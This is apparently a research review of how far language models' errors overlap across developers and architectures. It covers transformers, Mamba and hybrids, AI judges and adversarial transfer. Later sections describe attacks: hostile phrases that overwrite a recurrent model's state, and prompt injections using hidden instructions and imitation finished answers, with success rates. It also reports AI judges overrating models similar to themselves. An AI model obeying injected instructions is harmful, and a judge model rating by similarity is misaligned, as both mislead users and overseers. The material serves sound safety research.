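The last three rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to a pair's agreement while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architecture labels give the same wrong answer 40% of the time, three times the chance rate. If they share both, the rate is 54%. Choosing models that differ in both respects therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

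High accuracy can cancel that benefit. According to the regression, two models that are each two standard deviations more accurate than average also agree 54% of the time, even if they have different developers and labels. Designers normally want the most accurate models, whose errors overlap most. But the regression accounts for only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so a designer could still find pairs of accurate models with less overlap than it predicts.

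Even the 7.6 points for a shared architecture label probably overstate the effect of architecture. Well over a hundred of the 349 models are labelled Qwen2, and the names of many suggest that individuals made them by adapting or merging Alibaba's Qwen models. The regression treats these individuals as separate developers and has no term for common weights, so it attributes similarity due to inherited weights to the shared label. Nearly all the labels refer to kinds of transformer, so the figure is also very weak evidence about the effect of replacing attention with recurrence.

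### Do more accurate models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues examined the same trend with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but it compares the probabilities that two models assign to every option. Let p1(o) and p2(o) be the probabilities the two models give to option o, and let m1 and m2 be their average probabilities for the correct option. Then, for questions with k options,

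observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ p1(o) · p2(o)

expected agreement = m1 · m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2) · the average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed figure is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected figure is what that probability would be if the models were independent and each spread the probability it didn't place on the correct answer evenly over the wrong options.

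Models A and B from the first section were both right on 720 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 120, and they chose the same wrong option on 90 of those 120. If each model puts all its probability on the option it chooses, observed agreement is 0.81, expected agreement is 0.653 and CAPA is 0.45. If they had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would have been 0.19. Kappa would have been 0.5 in both cases.

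Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from 14 subjects, and the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The rise appeared in every MMLU-Pro subject. It was steeper among models further trained to follow instructions than among base models, which lack that training.

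Goel and colleagues tested whether accurate models make similar mistakes because they miss only the hardest questions, on which all models may err alike. They sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was almost constant across levels of difficulty and rose only slightly for the hardest questions.

That result also eases a concern about faulty answer keys, which inflate the overlap most for the best models and so could create a false trend. Questions with wrong answers in the key would tend to rank among the "hardest", because most good models would be marked wrong on them, so a large effect should have produced a sharper rise there. But key errors could still contribute to the overlap among the strongest models, and Kim and colleagues did not check their answer key by hand.

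CAPA can make hesitant models look independent when they are not. Suppose a model gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three others on every question. When the model is compared with itself, its observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero. If accurate models are also more confident, some of the trend could come from confidence alone. Goel and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each model's preferred answer, and again with the original error-consistency measure, and similarity still rose. A fourth measure, which compares the models' probability distributions without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

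Both studies use the Hugging Face leaderboard and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. HELM is a partly separate check, and accuracy had a larger effect there. The trend is therefore fairly well supported for multiple-choice questions, but Goel and colleagues point out that people mostly use these models to write free text, where similarity is harder to measure.

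### What the few recurrent models show

Kim and colleagues' data include Falcon3-Mamba and three Jamba hybrids, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate the overlap in mistakes without running any models.

Goel and colleagues did make a small comparison. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon3 family in both transformer and Mamba versions at about 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared both versions with each other and with two transformers from other developers. The numbers are CAPA values:

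| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3-Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3-Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse. The base models fit this reading, since the closest pair is the two models from the same family. The instruction-tuned models fit it less well, because the Falcon3 transformer had more in common with Llama and Mistral than with the Mamba model from its own family. In all four comparisons with transformers from outside the family, the Mamba model's overlap was less than half that of the Falcon3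 transformer.

Recurrence may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose versions of Llama and Mistral whose accuracy was within five points of the Mamba model's, but they did not report matching the two Falcon3 models this way. In Kim and colleagues' list, the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer answered 41% of questions correctly and Falcon3-Mamba answered 34%. More accurate models tend to overlap more, and CAPA can be low for models with low confidence in their answers, so a gap in ability could produce part of this pattern. The table also covers only one recurrent model, in two versions, so controlled comparisons of the two architectures are still needed.

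### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Multiple-choice questions have only a few possible wrong answers. Researchers have also measured how much models' errors overlap on tasks where an error can be large or small.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with outcomes that were already known. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

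Because the models could have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three had been correct and extremely confident. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78. He describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and notes that the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

This overstates the case because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. If two forecasters each pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the events happen, their errors will correlate at 0.75 even though their forecasts are unrelated. Both forecasts tend to be too low when the event happens and too high when it does not. Two perfect forecasters would also have identical errors on a coin toss, since both would correctly give it a probability of 0.5. The coefficient of 0.77 is still relevant to averaging,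 because it means three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But it does not distinguish shared mistakes from shared uncertainty, and the human figures are comparable only if they come from the same kind of question.

Spiro's other results are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Their mean squared errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, roughly twice the 0.084 of the website's human community, so much of the error was avoidable. The study does not compare architectures. Spiro says the three models differ in architecture, but he also lists their shared transformer design as a possible cause of the overlap.

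Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar problem. They asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. A model's error was its rating minus the human one. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for models from different companies, and coming from the same company added only 0.02, not statistically distinguishable from zero. But a careless human rating shifts every model's error by the same amount, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

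Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested models on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered 529 such questions, about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of +1.

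The models were not good at this. Depending on the model, single answers fell within about a factor of three of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. To see what the errors had in common, Fortuna and Bertalanič split each one into parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its typical error on this question + the deviation of this particular answer

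For the median model, the typical error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance in its errors. Separate answers to the same question deviated from that typical error in practically unrelated ways. Across all questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91 because both answers included the model's typical error on each question. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern for separately written programs.

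The correlation between single answers fell to 0.59 when the answers came from different models. The typical errors of two models correlated at 0.83 on average, but a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. Methods less sensitive to such extremes gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.67.

All 15 models also pulled their estimates towards a middle value of about two million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. A model would typically underestimate a true value of one trillion by a factor of about 100. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend by fitting a straight line to each model's errors as a function of the true value. This also removes most of the false correlation that comes from subtracting the same true value from every estimate. The models' typical errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after this correction, which is stronger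 evidence of shared mistakes than the higher figure for forecasts.

The researchers also audited the answer key and found possible errors for 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the average error per question by about 5%, so a faulty key is not the main source of the overlap. After the same correction, the correlation was somewhat lower, at 0.58, on a second set of 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition.

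In this study, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. In the leaderboard results, by contrast, a shared developer and a shared label both increased agreement. But 15 models from several families provide few same-family pairs, so a modest difference could easily go undetected. Still, the result suggests that choosing a different brand of model does little to prevent shared mistakes on this kind of task. The models include members of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all transformers, so the study provides no evidence about recurrent networks.

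Errors are less correlated on ORCA, a benchmark of everyday calculations, where correlations between pairs of models range from 0.38 to 0.65. Models may be more likely to err independently on calculations than on questions that depend on partly learned facts. However, we cannot rank these tasks by their coefficients alone, because the studies use different models and define errors differently.

### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

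Researchers compared the errors of image classifiers before those of language models. As the first section described, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that convolutional networks shared more errors with one another than people did. Their 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, also included vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them through attention. Goel and colleagues cite it for an early trend of models making more human-like mistakes when trained on more data. This suggests that training data affects which pictures a classifier gets wrong, but neither study establishes how much switching from convolution to attention matters when the data stays the same.

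### How shared errors affect AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The judge then marks a model correct whenever the two agree, which gives

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong

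Suppose a judge grades a model on 1,000 questions by marking its answers correct when they match the judge's own. The judge gets 200 questions wrong and the model gets 400 wrong. Both are wrong on 160, and on 96 of these they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks correct. The judge also marks the model wrong on the 40 questions that the model got right and the judge got wrong. The model therefore appears to be 65.6% accurate, 5.6 points above its true accuracy of 60%. If the two had erred independently on four-option questions, the judge would have understated the model's accuracy by about nine points.

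On HELM, each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Several judges also gave especially generous ratings to models from their own company. The overrating of less accurate models is more worrying for safety, because a strong model checking a weaker one will accept many of the errors it was supposed to catch.

Goel and colleagues had nine models give explicit verdicts on other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge graded 38 or 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

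The preference extended beyond the judge's own family. On average, a judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with its similarity to the models it graded. More accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. Among equally accurate models, a 0.1 increase in CAPA was associated with a score 4 to 12 points higher.

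This control is imperfect because the models reasoned step by step when they wrote free-text answers but not when they took the multiple-choice test. Some may therefore have deserved higher scores than their measured accuracy implies. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and there is no reliable method for this yet.

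Overlap also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples, then trained larger models on those labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two models were less similar at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the smaller model had. On examples that the small model got right but a version of the larger model trained on correct labels got wrong, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was right 42% of the time.

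### People whom every system gets wrong

For someone applying for jobs or seeking a diagnosis, the average error rate matters less than whether any available system gets their case right. *Ecosystem-level analysis of deployed machine learning reveals homogeneous outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found people whom every available system misclassified, across text, image and speech systems. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly.

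Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate a similar problem in hiring. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none, which is about what we would expect from five or six independent firms. If every firm used the same model, three quarters would get no interview.

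Random ranking is a harsh standard for comparison, because competent recruiters should also agree that some applicants don't fit. The simulation therefore measures how much the models' choices overlap, not how many people they reject unfairly. Exclusion was somewhat higher when all firms used models from one company, or the latest model from each company, than when they chose models at random, but the differences were fairly small.

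Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire one person, and judged the results against their own ratings of the applicants. Firms did worst when they all used the same model and best when they used the latest model from each AI developer. The latest models' mistakes overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

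## Which weaknesses do transformers and recurrent models share, and which belong to one of them?

Neither transformers nor the best-known state space models can reliably follow a long series of changes without writing down intermediate steps. Recurrent models also struggle to reproduce long texts because their state has a fixed size. An attacker may also be able to overwrite that state, which a pure transformer does not have, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

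### A shared limit on tracking changes

State tracking means working out the state of something by applying a series of changes in order. One example is finding where ball 5 ends up from a written list of swaps among five balls in a row, such as ball 1 with ball 3, then ball 3 with ball 5. Other examples are following the variables in a program and following a chess game from a list of start and target squares.

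Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that Mamba and its forerunner S4 face much the same limit here as transformers, because both kinds of model belong to a class of computations called TC⁰. A circuit in this class has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. It can grow wider for longer inputs, and its gates can count how many of their inputs are switched on. Most experts believe the five-ball task needs a circuit whose depth grows with the number of swaps. Nobody has proved this, so the conclusion that these models can't solve the task for any number of swaps depends on that conjecture.

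It may seem odd that a recurrent model falls into this class, since it reads its input one token at a time. The reason is the simple form of its update. If b(t) is what Mamba-2 adds to its state at step t, the rule from the first section gives, after three steps from an empty state,

h(3) = α(3)α(2) · b(1) + α(3) · b(2) + b(3)

The αs are ordinary numbers, so their product is the same in any order. A computer can therefore work out all the terms in parallel and add them up. But the order of swaps matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB.

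The experimental results matched the theory. Neither transformers nor the two state space models learned to combine long series of permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple nonlinear recurrent network learned to do so with one layer. The transformers and state space models also did poorly on easier tracking tasks that the theorem does not rule out.

The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so a model with enough layers can still handle a short series of swaps. It also assumes that the model answers immediately. If the model first writes out the position of the balls after every swap, the limit no longer applies in the same way, because the model does a new round of computation for each token it writes. But when a system must answer directly, Mamba is in theory no safeguard against a transformer's errors on long tracking tasks. These accuracy tests did not measure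 whether the two would give the same wrong answers.

### How newer recurrent designs escape

The simplest tracking task is to work out whether a light is on or off after a list of switch flips. A recurrent model can do this by storing +1 for on and −1 for off, and multiplying its state by −1 at each flip. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by α, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the multiplication can shrink the state but never reverse its sign. An update's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent networks with finite precision cannot solve this task if their updates have only positive eigenvalues.

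Counting in threes needs a rotation. If each count turns the state by 120 degrees, three counts bring it back to where it started. Mamba-3 can rotate its state, and *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) measured the effect. The scores are scaled so that guessing appears to earn about zero and a perfect model earns 100:

| Model | Light switch | Counting in threes | Arithmetic |
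|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 95 | 96 |

Rotating the state by the same angle at every step does not help, because the model must rotate it only for certain inputs.

Rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, so they suit counting better than tracking swaps. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) added a reflection to Mamba-3's update, and the model did better at a simulated shell game, where the order of swaps matters.

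The Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid can already perform such a reflection because their update includes a factor of 2. If the state holds 3 under a and 1 under c, the update can swap the two values. Without the factor, it can at most turn both into 2, and the state then no longer records which variable held which number. Some recent hybrids leave the factor out, so a modern recurrent layer can't necessarily track swaps.

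*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the designs by what they can compute. Transformers and Mamba are at the bottom, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are above them, and nonlinear recurrent networks are at the top. Results from training on artificial tasks followed the same order. DeltaNet-type models and nonlinear recurrent networks learned to multiply long series of matrices, but transformers and Mamba did not. Only the nonlinear recurrent networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

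The extra power of nonlinear recurrent networks makes them slower to train. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the researchers estimate that the parallel computation is about 16 to 20 steps deep for the efficient designs and 256 to 400 for nonlinear networks. The recurrent models that would best complement a transformer in tracking are therefore the hardest to train at scale.

### Copying and looking things up

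Recurrent models are at a disadvantage when they have to repeat a text exactly. A state of 10 bits can take 1,024 different values, and each value leads to one fixed output. There are 17,576 possible strings of three letters, so a model with this state can copy fewer than 6% of them correctly, however well its developers train it. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general version. If the state can take M values and each of the L tokens in a random text comes from a vocabulary of D,

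share copied correctly ≤ M / Dᴸ

Real states are much larger. A state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token beyond that divides the maximum success rate by 50,000.

A transformer can copy a text without compressing it. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original text and outputs the token that came next. This goes wrong only if the sequence occurs more than once in the original. In a random text of L tokens, drawn from D possible tokens, the probability that some sequence of n tokens repeats is less than L²/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters and sequences of five letters, that is under 0.8%.

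Transformers' method of copying gives them a weakness of their own. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences in the text, a transformer that had learned to copy did well with repeats of up to four tokens, but its accuracy began to fall at five. They also cite work by Liu and colleagues on "flip-flop" sequences, which require a model to keep track of a small piece of stored information. Transformers fail on unfamiliar versions of this task, while LSTMs, an older kind of nonlinear recurrent network, handle them easily.

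Copying is also harder for recurrent models to learn. With about 160 million parameters each, transformers needed a hundredth of the training examples that Mamba did. When models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens were tested on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, and a transformer with a specially designed position encoding stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

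The same gap appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size and the same training data. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text. But the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The largest Mamba also failed completely at copying 300 tokens of text with the words in random order. Its state may have been large enough to hold them, in which case it failed because it had not learned to use its state that way.

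The two 2.8-billion-parameter models were about equally good at answering questions on short paragraphs, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs grew longer. This suggests that the gap matters outside artificial tests, although there were only 50 questions for each length.

Whether a recurrent model or a transformer does badly on a search task can depend on where the search term appears in the prompt. When the term came after the text, the recurrent models had to store everything and did badly on long inputs. When it came first, they could ignore whatever didn't match, and they solved the task perfectly at lengths beyond those in training. Two of the three kinds of transformer did worse than the recurrent models in that case.

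### When different weaknesses produce the same failure

Some tasks require both tracking and lookup, like the longer version of the one-line program in the first section. This table shows which designs can solve each kind of task for inputs of any length, according to the theory:

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | Gated DeltaNet with swaps | Hybrid of attention and that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
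| Follow a series of swaps | no | no | yes | yes |
| Look up an item in a long list | yes | no | no | yes |
| Follow swaps, then look up the result | no | no | no | yes |

The "no" entries for transformers, and for Mamba in the first row, assume the unproven conjecture. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in their Olmo Hybrid experiments, which tested all of these models except Mamba. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, and the recurrent model's fell as the list grew. On the combined task, both declined while the hybrid held up.

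The first two columns show that Mamba fails at everything the transformer fails at, and also at lookup. On these tasks, Mamba therefore cannot catch any of the transformer's failures, though a transformer can catch some of Mamba's. Gated DeltaNet with swaps is better for checking the transformer because it can do the tracking that the transformer cannot. But both fail on the combined task, for different reasons.

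How much the errors overlap therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a test has 100 long tasks of each kind, and both models fail exactly where the theory predicts. The transformer and the Gated DeltaNet model each fail on 200 of the 300 tasks, but they fail together on only 100. Phi is −0.5, so they fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. Now add 700 easy questions that both models get right. Each model's error rate drops to 20% and the joint error rate to 10%, but phi rises to about 0.38, although neither model has changed. To find out whether a second architecture helps, a designer has to test it on the kinds of input the system will receive.

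### Overwriting a recurrent model's state

After processing a misleading passage, a transformer can still attend to the text before it. A pure recurrent model has only its state, so it cannot recover information erased from that state. Le Mercier and colleagues used this to attack Mamba. Some inputs make the model sharply shrink its old state and write something new. If each token left 30% of the earlier contents, less than 0.1% would remain after six tokens. The researchers proved that a short sequence containing suitable tokens can overwrite most of the stored information in this way, and that the same argument applies to Mamba-2.

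Their test used the titles and abstracts of 120 scientific papers, each with two true-or-false questions. The model read one abstract, then a short hostile phrase, then six irrelevant abstracts, and finally the questions. Because guessing earns 50%, the researchers rescaled the results:

score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5, or zero if accuracy is below 0.5

Mamba-2.8b scored 0.242 without a hostile phrase and 0.091 with one, averaged over seven phrases, a drop of 62%. Accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%. Five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect, of 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two made almost no difference. Reminding the model just before the questions to focus on the target abstract reduced the drop in score to about 40%.

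In a separate experiment, a phrase saying that the earlier text had been deleted lowered the model's score by 7.5 points. A phrase with the same structure saying that the text had been kept still lowered it by 5.4, so the model was not simply following an instruction to forget. If harmless text can have this effect, a recurrent model may lose information in ordinary use as well as under attack.

Comparing Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, its matched transformer, gives little evidence about whether this weakness is specific to recurrent models. Pythia's score rose slightly under attack, but it started at only 0.033, or 51.7% accuracy. That is close to guessing, so the score had little room to fall, and neither the rise nor the apparent resistance means much.

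SmolLM3, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, is a better comparison because it can do the task. It answered every question correctly without an attack and almost every question under attack. But unlike Mamba-2.8b, SmolLM3 was trained to follow instructions, and the test was so easy for it that a modest weakening would not show. The hybrid Jamba did equally well, although it consists mostly of Mamba blocks. Its attention layers may have protected it, or the test may have been too easy for any instruction-trained model.

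Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-trained Mamba of comparable size. Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct comes fairly close, and the same developer makes a transformer counterpart. Testing both on harder questions would separate the effect of architecture from that of training much better. Until then, the evidence for an architectural weakness is mainly the mathematics of the state, which is sound, and a moderate drop in performance in one model that was already not very good at the task.

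Results for Mamba-2 are less clear. It scored only 0.117 without an attack, and some of the seven phrases improved its score. An automated search then found 37 phrases, out of 95 tried, that reduced its score to zero, although its accuracy fell only from about 56% to about 46%.

The researchers also report that the strength of the signal leaving Mamba's 29th block predicts the damage almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.97. But with the reminder in place, their published figures for the seven phrases and the clean condition give a correlation between signal strength and score of only about −0.1. Changing one phrase's score from 0.275 to zero brings the correlation back to −0.97. An appendix to the paper explains that an error in reading the model's answers would give that phrase an accuracy of zero, so the researchers probably calculated the reported correlation before they corrected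 the error. The middle blocks may still matter, since a search for inputs that strengthen the signal there found effective ones.

### Weaknesses that carry over from transformers

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a text that a model is supposed to process, such as a document to be summarised, and the model follows it. The problem is well known in transformers. Le Mercier and colleagues tested it on Jamba and two Llama transformers with three tasks, including spam detection. The figures are the success rates of the attack:

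| Model | Hidden instruction alone | Preceded by an imitation of a finished answer | Preceded by several such additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini (hybrid) | 49% | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 40% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (transformer) | 27% | 40% | 17% |

All three models followed many of the hidden instructions, so adding recurrent layers does not eliminate prompt injection. The attack works because transformer and recurrent language models both receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

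The researchers also see evidence of a weakness specific to Jamba, because the combined additions raised the attack success rate by 25 points on Jamba and lowered it by 11 on the larger Llama. But they attribute the drop to one ingredient, an instruction to ignore earlier text, which on its own made attacks on the larger Llama less successful. The imitation of a finished answer, which accounted for most of the attack's effect on Mamba in the earlier test, multiplied the success rate by about 1.46 in both Jamba and the larger Llama. The table is good evidence of a shared weakness but weak evidence of one specific to Jamba, because the results vary widely between tasks and the models also differ in training.

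State space models, like other image classifiers, can be fooled by tiny changes to an image. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained five small state space classifiers, one of which, Mega, also uses attention. The classifiers correctly labelled 70% to 79% of the unaltered images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most about 3% of its range, each classifier labelled less than 1% correctly.

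Training on altered images helped, as it does with other networks. It raised S4's accuracy under the strongest attack to 31%, but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 79% to 65%. Results for Mega, which uses attention, varied with the training method and the dataset. On altered photographs, Mega reached 37.5% with a training method called TRADES, compared with 27% to 33% for the purely recurrent models, but it came last, at 26%, with another standard method. On handwritten digits, again with TRADES, Mega reached only 11%, compared with 89% for S4. These results do not consistently support Qi and colleagues' conclusion that attention gives the best balance between resistance and ordinary accuracy. The study includes no pure transformer, and it does not test whether the same altered image fools several models.

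Both transformers and hybrids do worse on long inputs. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the transformer Olmo 3 7B fell from 95.8 at about 4,000 tokens to 70.9 at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid fell from 92.8 to 76.9 when its developers extended it to long texts in the same way. A version of the hybrid without the usual encoding of token positions scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, so part of the released hybrid's advantage comes from that change and not directly from recurrence.

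These experiments provide little evidence about hallucination or social bias. Le Mercier and colleagues used only true-or-false questions and did not test free text, conversations or tasks where a model acts on its own. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, so they could have picked up the same false claims and prejudices, but their retrieval scores do not show whether they did.

Studies of the models' internal workings could help to show which weaknesses they share. According to Le Mercier and colleagues, Sharma and others traced factual knowledge in Mamba to its middle layers, using methods first developed for transformers. However, transformers copy by looking up short sequences, which gives them an advantage over recurrent models. Two models could therefore store facts in similar places and still retrieve them differently. To explain shared errors, researchers would need to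 match the internal features of two models trained on the same text, then check whether the matching features are active when both models fail.

### Why hybrids can have the weaknesses of both

A hybrid model can both track swaps and look things up because it can be enough for one kind of layer to have the ability a task requires. This only works if the recurrent layers can do what the attention layers cannot. Jamba combines attention with the original Mamba layer, and both are in TC⁰. Stacking a fixed number of these layers stays in that class, so Jamba should fail on long series of swaps, as a transformer does. Olmo Hybrid avoids this limit because its recurrent layers can perform swaps.

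Olmo Hybrid's theoretical advantage over the transformer Olmo 3 is hard to see in ordinary benchmarks. Understanding code involves tracking variables, yet after the main phase of training the hybrid scored 17.1 on coding tests and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After the next phase they were almost level, at 32.9 and 32.1. The hybrid's clearest gain was on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, where it scored 43.1 to the transformer's 36.6. Merrill and colleagues argue that being able to perform a wider range of computations can help a model learn more efficiently in general, even on unrelated tasks.

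Combining attention and recurrent layers can make a model easier to attack. Like a transformer, a hybrid reads its instructions and its material as one stream, and its recurrent layers also have a state that an attacker could overwrite. If later layers rely on the output of those recurrent layers, damage to one part may be enough to cause a failure. But attention can also repair the damage by going back to the original text, so the outcome depends on how much the model relies on each kind of layer.

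The tests on hybrids support both possibilities. The seven hostile phrases had no real effect on Jamba. An automated search found one string that reduced its score to zero, but the string contained an end-of-text control marker and had the same effect on Mamba and the transformer Pythia. Three instruction-trained transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore do not count it as a clear case of an overwritten state. The result is better evidence that a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid can all fail on the same input.

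Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, was unaffected by that string and by six of the seven phrases. The seventh reduced its accuracy from about 95% to 84%. This is the clearest sign so far that plain text can weaken retrieval in a capable hybrid, but it is only one result, and the same phrase can cause other models' answers to be misread.

A hybrid may therefore be a poor backup for either of the designs it combines. It may follow the same hidden instruction as a transformer, or lose information to the same hostile phrase as a Mamba model. Olmo Hybrid could check a transformer's work on long tracking tasks, where theory and experiment both favour it, but it has no such advantage against attacks that exploit what the two models share.

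## Does an attack built against one architecture work on another?

Attacks often carry over from one architecture to another, but the rate depends as much on the attack as on the models. In a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers, attacks built on one convolutional network fooled the same transformer on 7.5% to 90.6% of the images, depending on the attack. Most of this research compares convolutional networks with transformers and rarely includes state space models. Spiking networks pose separate measurement problems.

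### Why transfer reveals a shared weakness

To create an adversarial example, an attacker starts with a picture that two models both label correctly and changes it so little that a person still recognises the object. The attacker uses only one model, the source, to find this change. If the altered picture also fools the second model, the target, both probably rely on something that the change disrupted. This method largely rules out two other explanations for a shared error, that the picture is simply hard to classify or that its reference label is wrong.

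The test needs two controls. One is the target's error rate on unaltered pictures, and the other is its error rate on pictures with random changes of the same size as the attack's, because any change of that size might have made the target fail.

For a system with a backup, the transfer rate translates directly into joint failures:

share of pictures on which both fail = success rate on the source × transfer rate

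If an attack fools the source model on 90% of pictures and the transfer rate is 25%, both the source and the target fail on 22.5% of pictures. Two independent classifiers with ordinary error rates of 1% would both fail on only 0.01%, so the attack makes joint failure more than 2,000 times as likely.

### Shared features or nearby boundaries

One explanation for why attacks transfer between architectures is that different networks learn the same fragile features. A fragile feature is a pattern, often too faint for people to notice, that helps to predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered each training picture until a network mistook it for another class, then gave it that class's label. A dog that the network mistook for a cat, for example, was labelled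 "cat". To a person, most of the new labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures labelled 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish the classes in ordinary photographs.

In the same study, some architectures learned more than others from pictures altered to fool ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Attacks built on ResNet-50 also more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these pictures, as the theory predicts.

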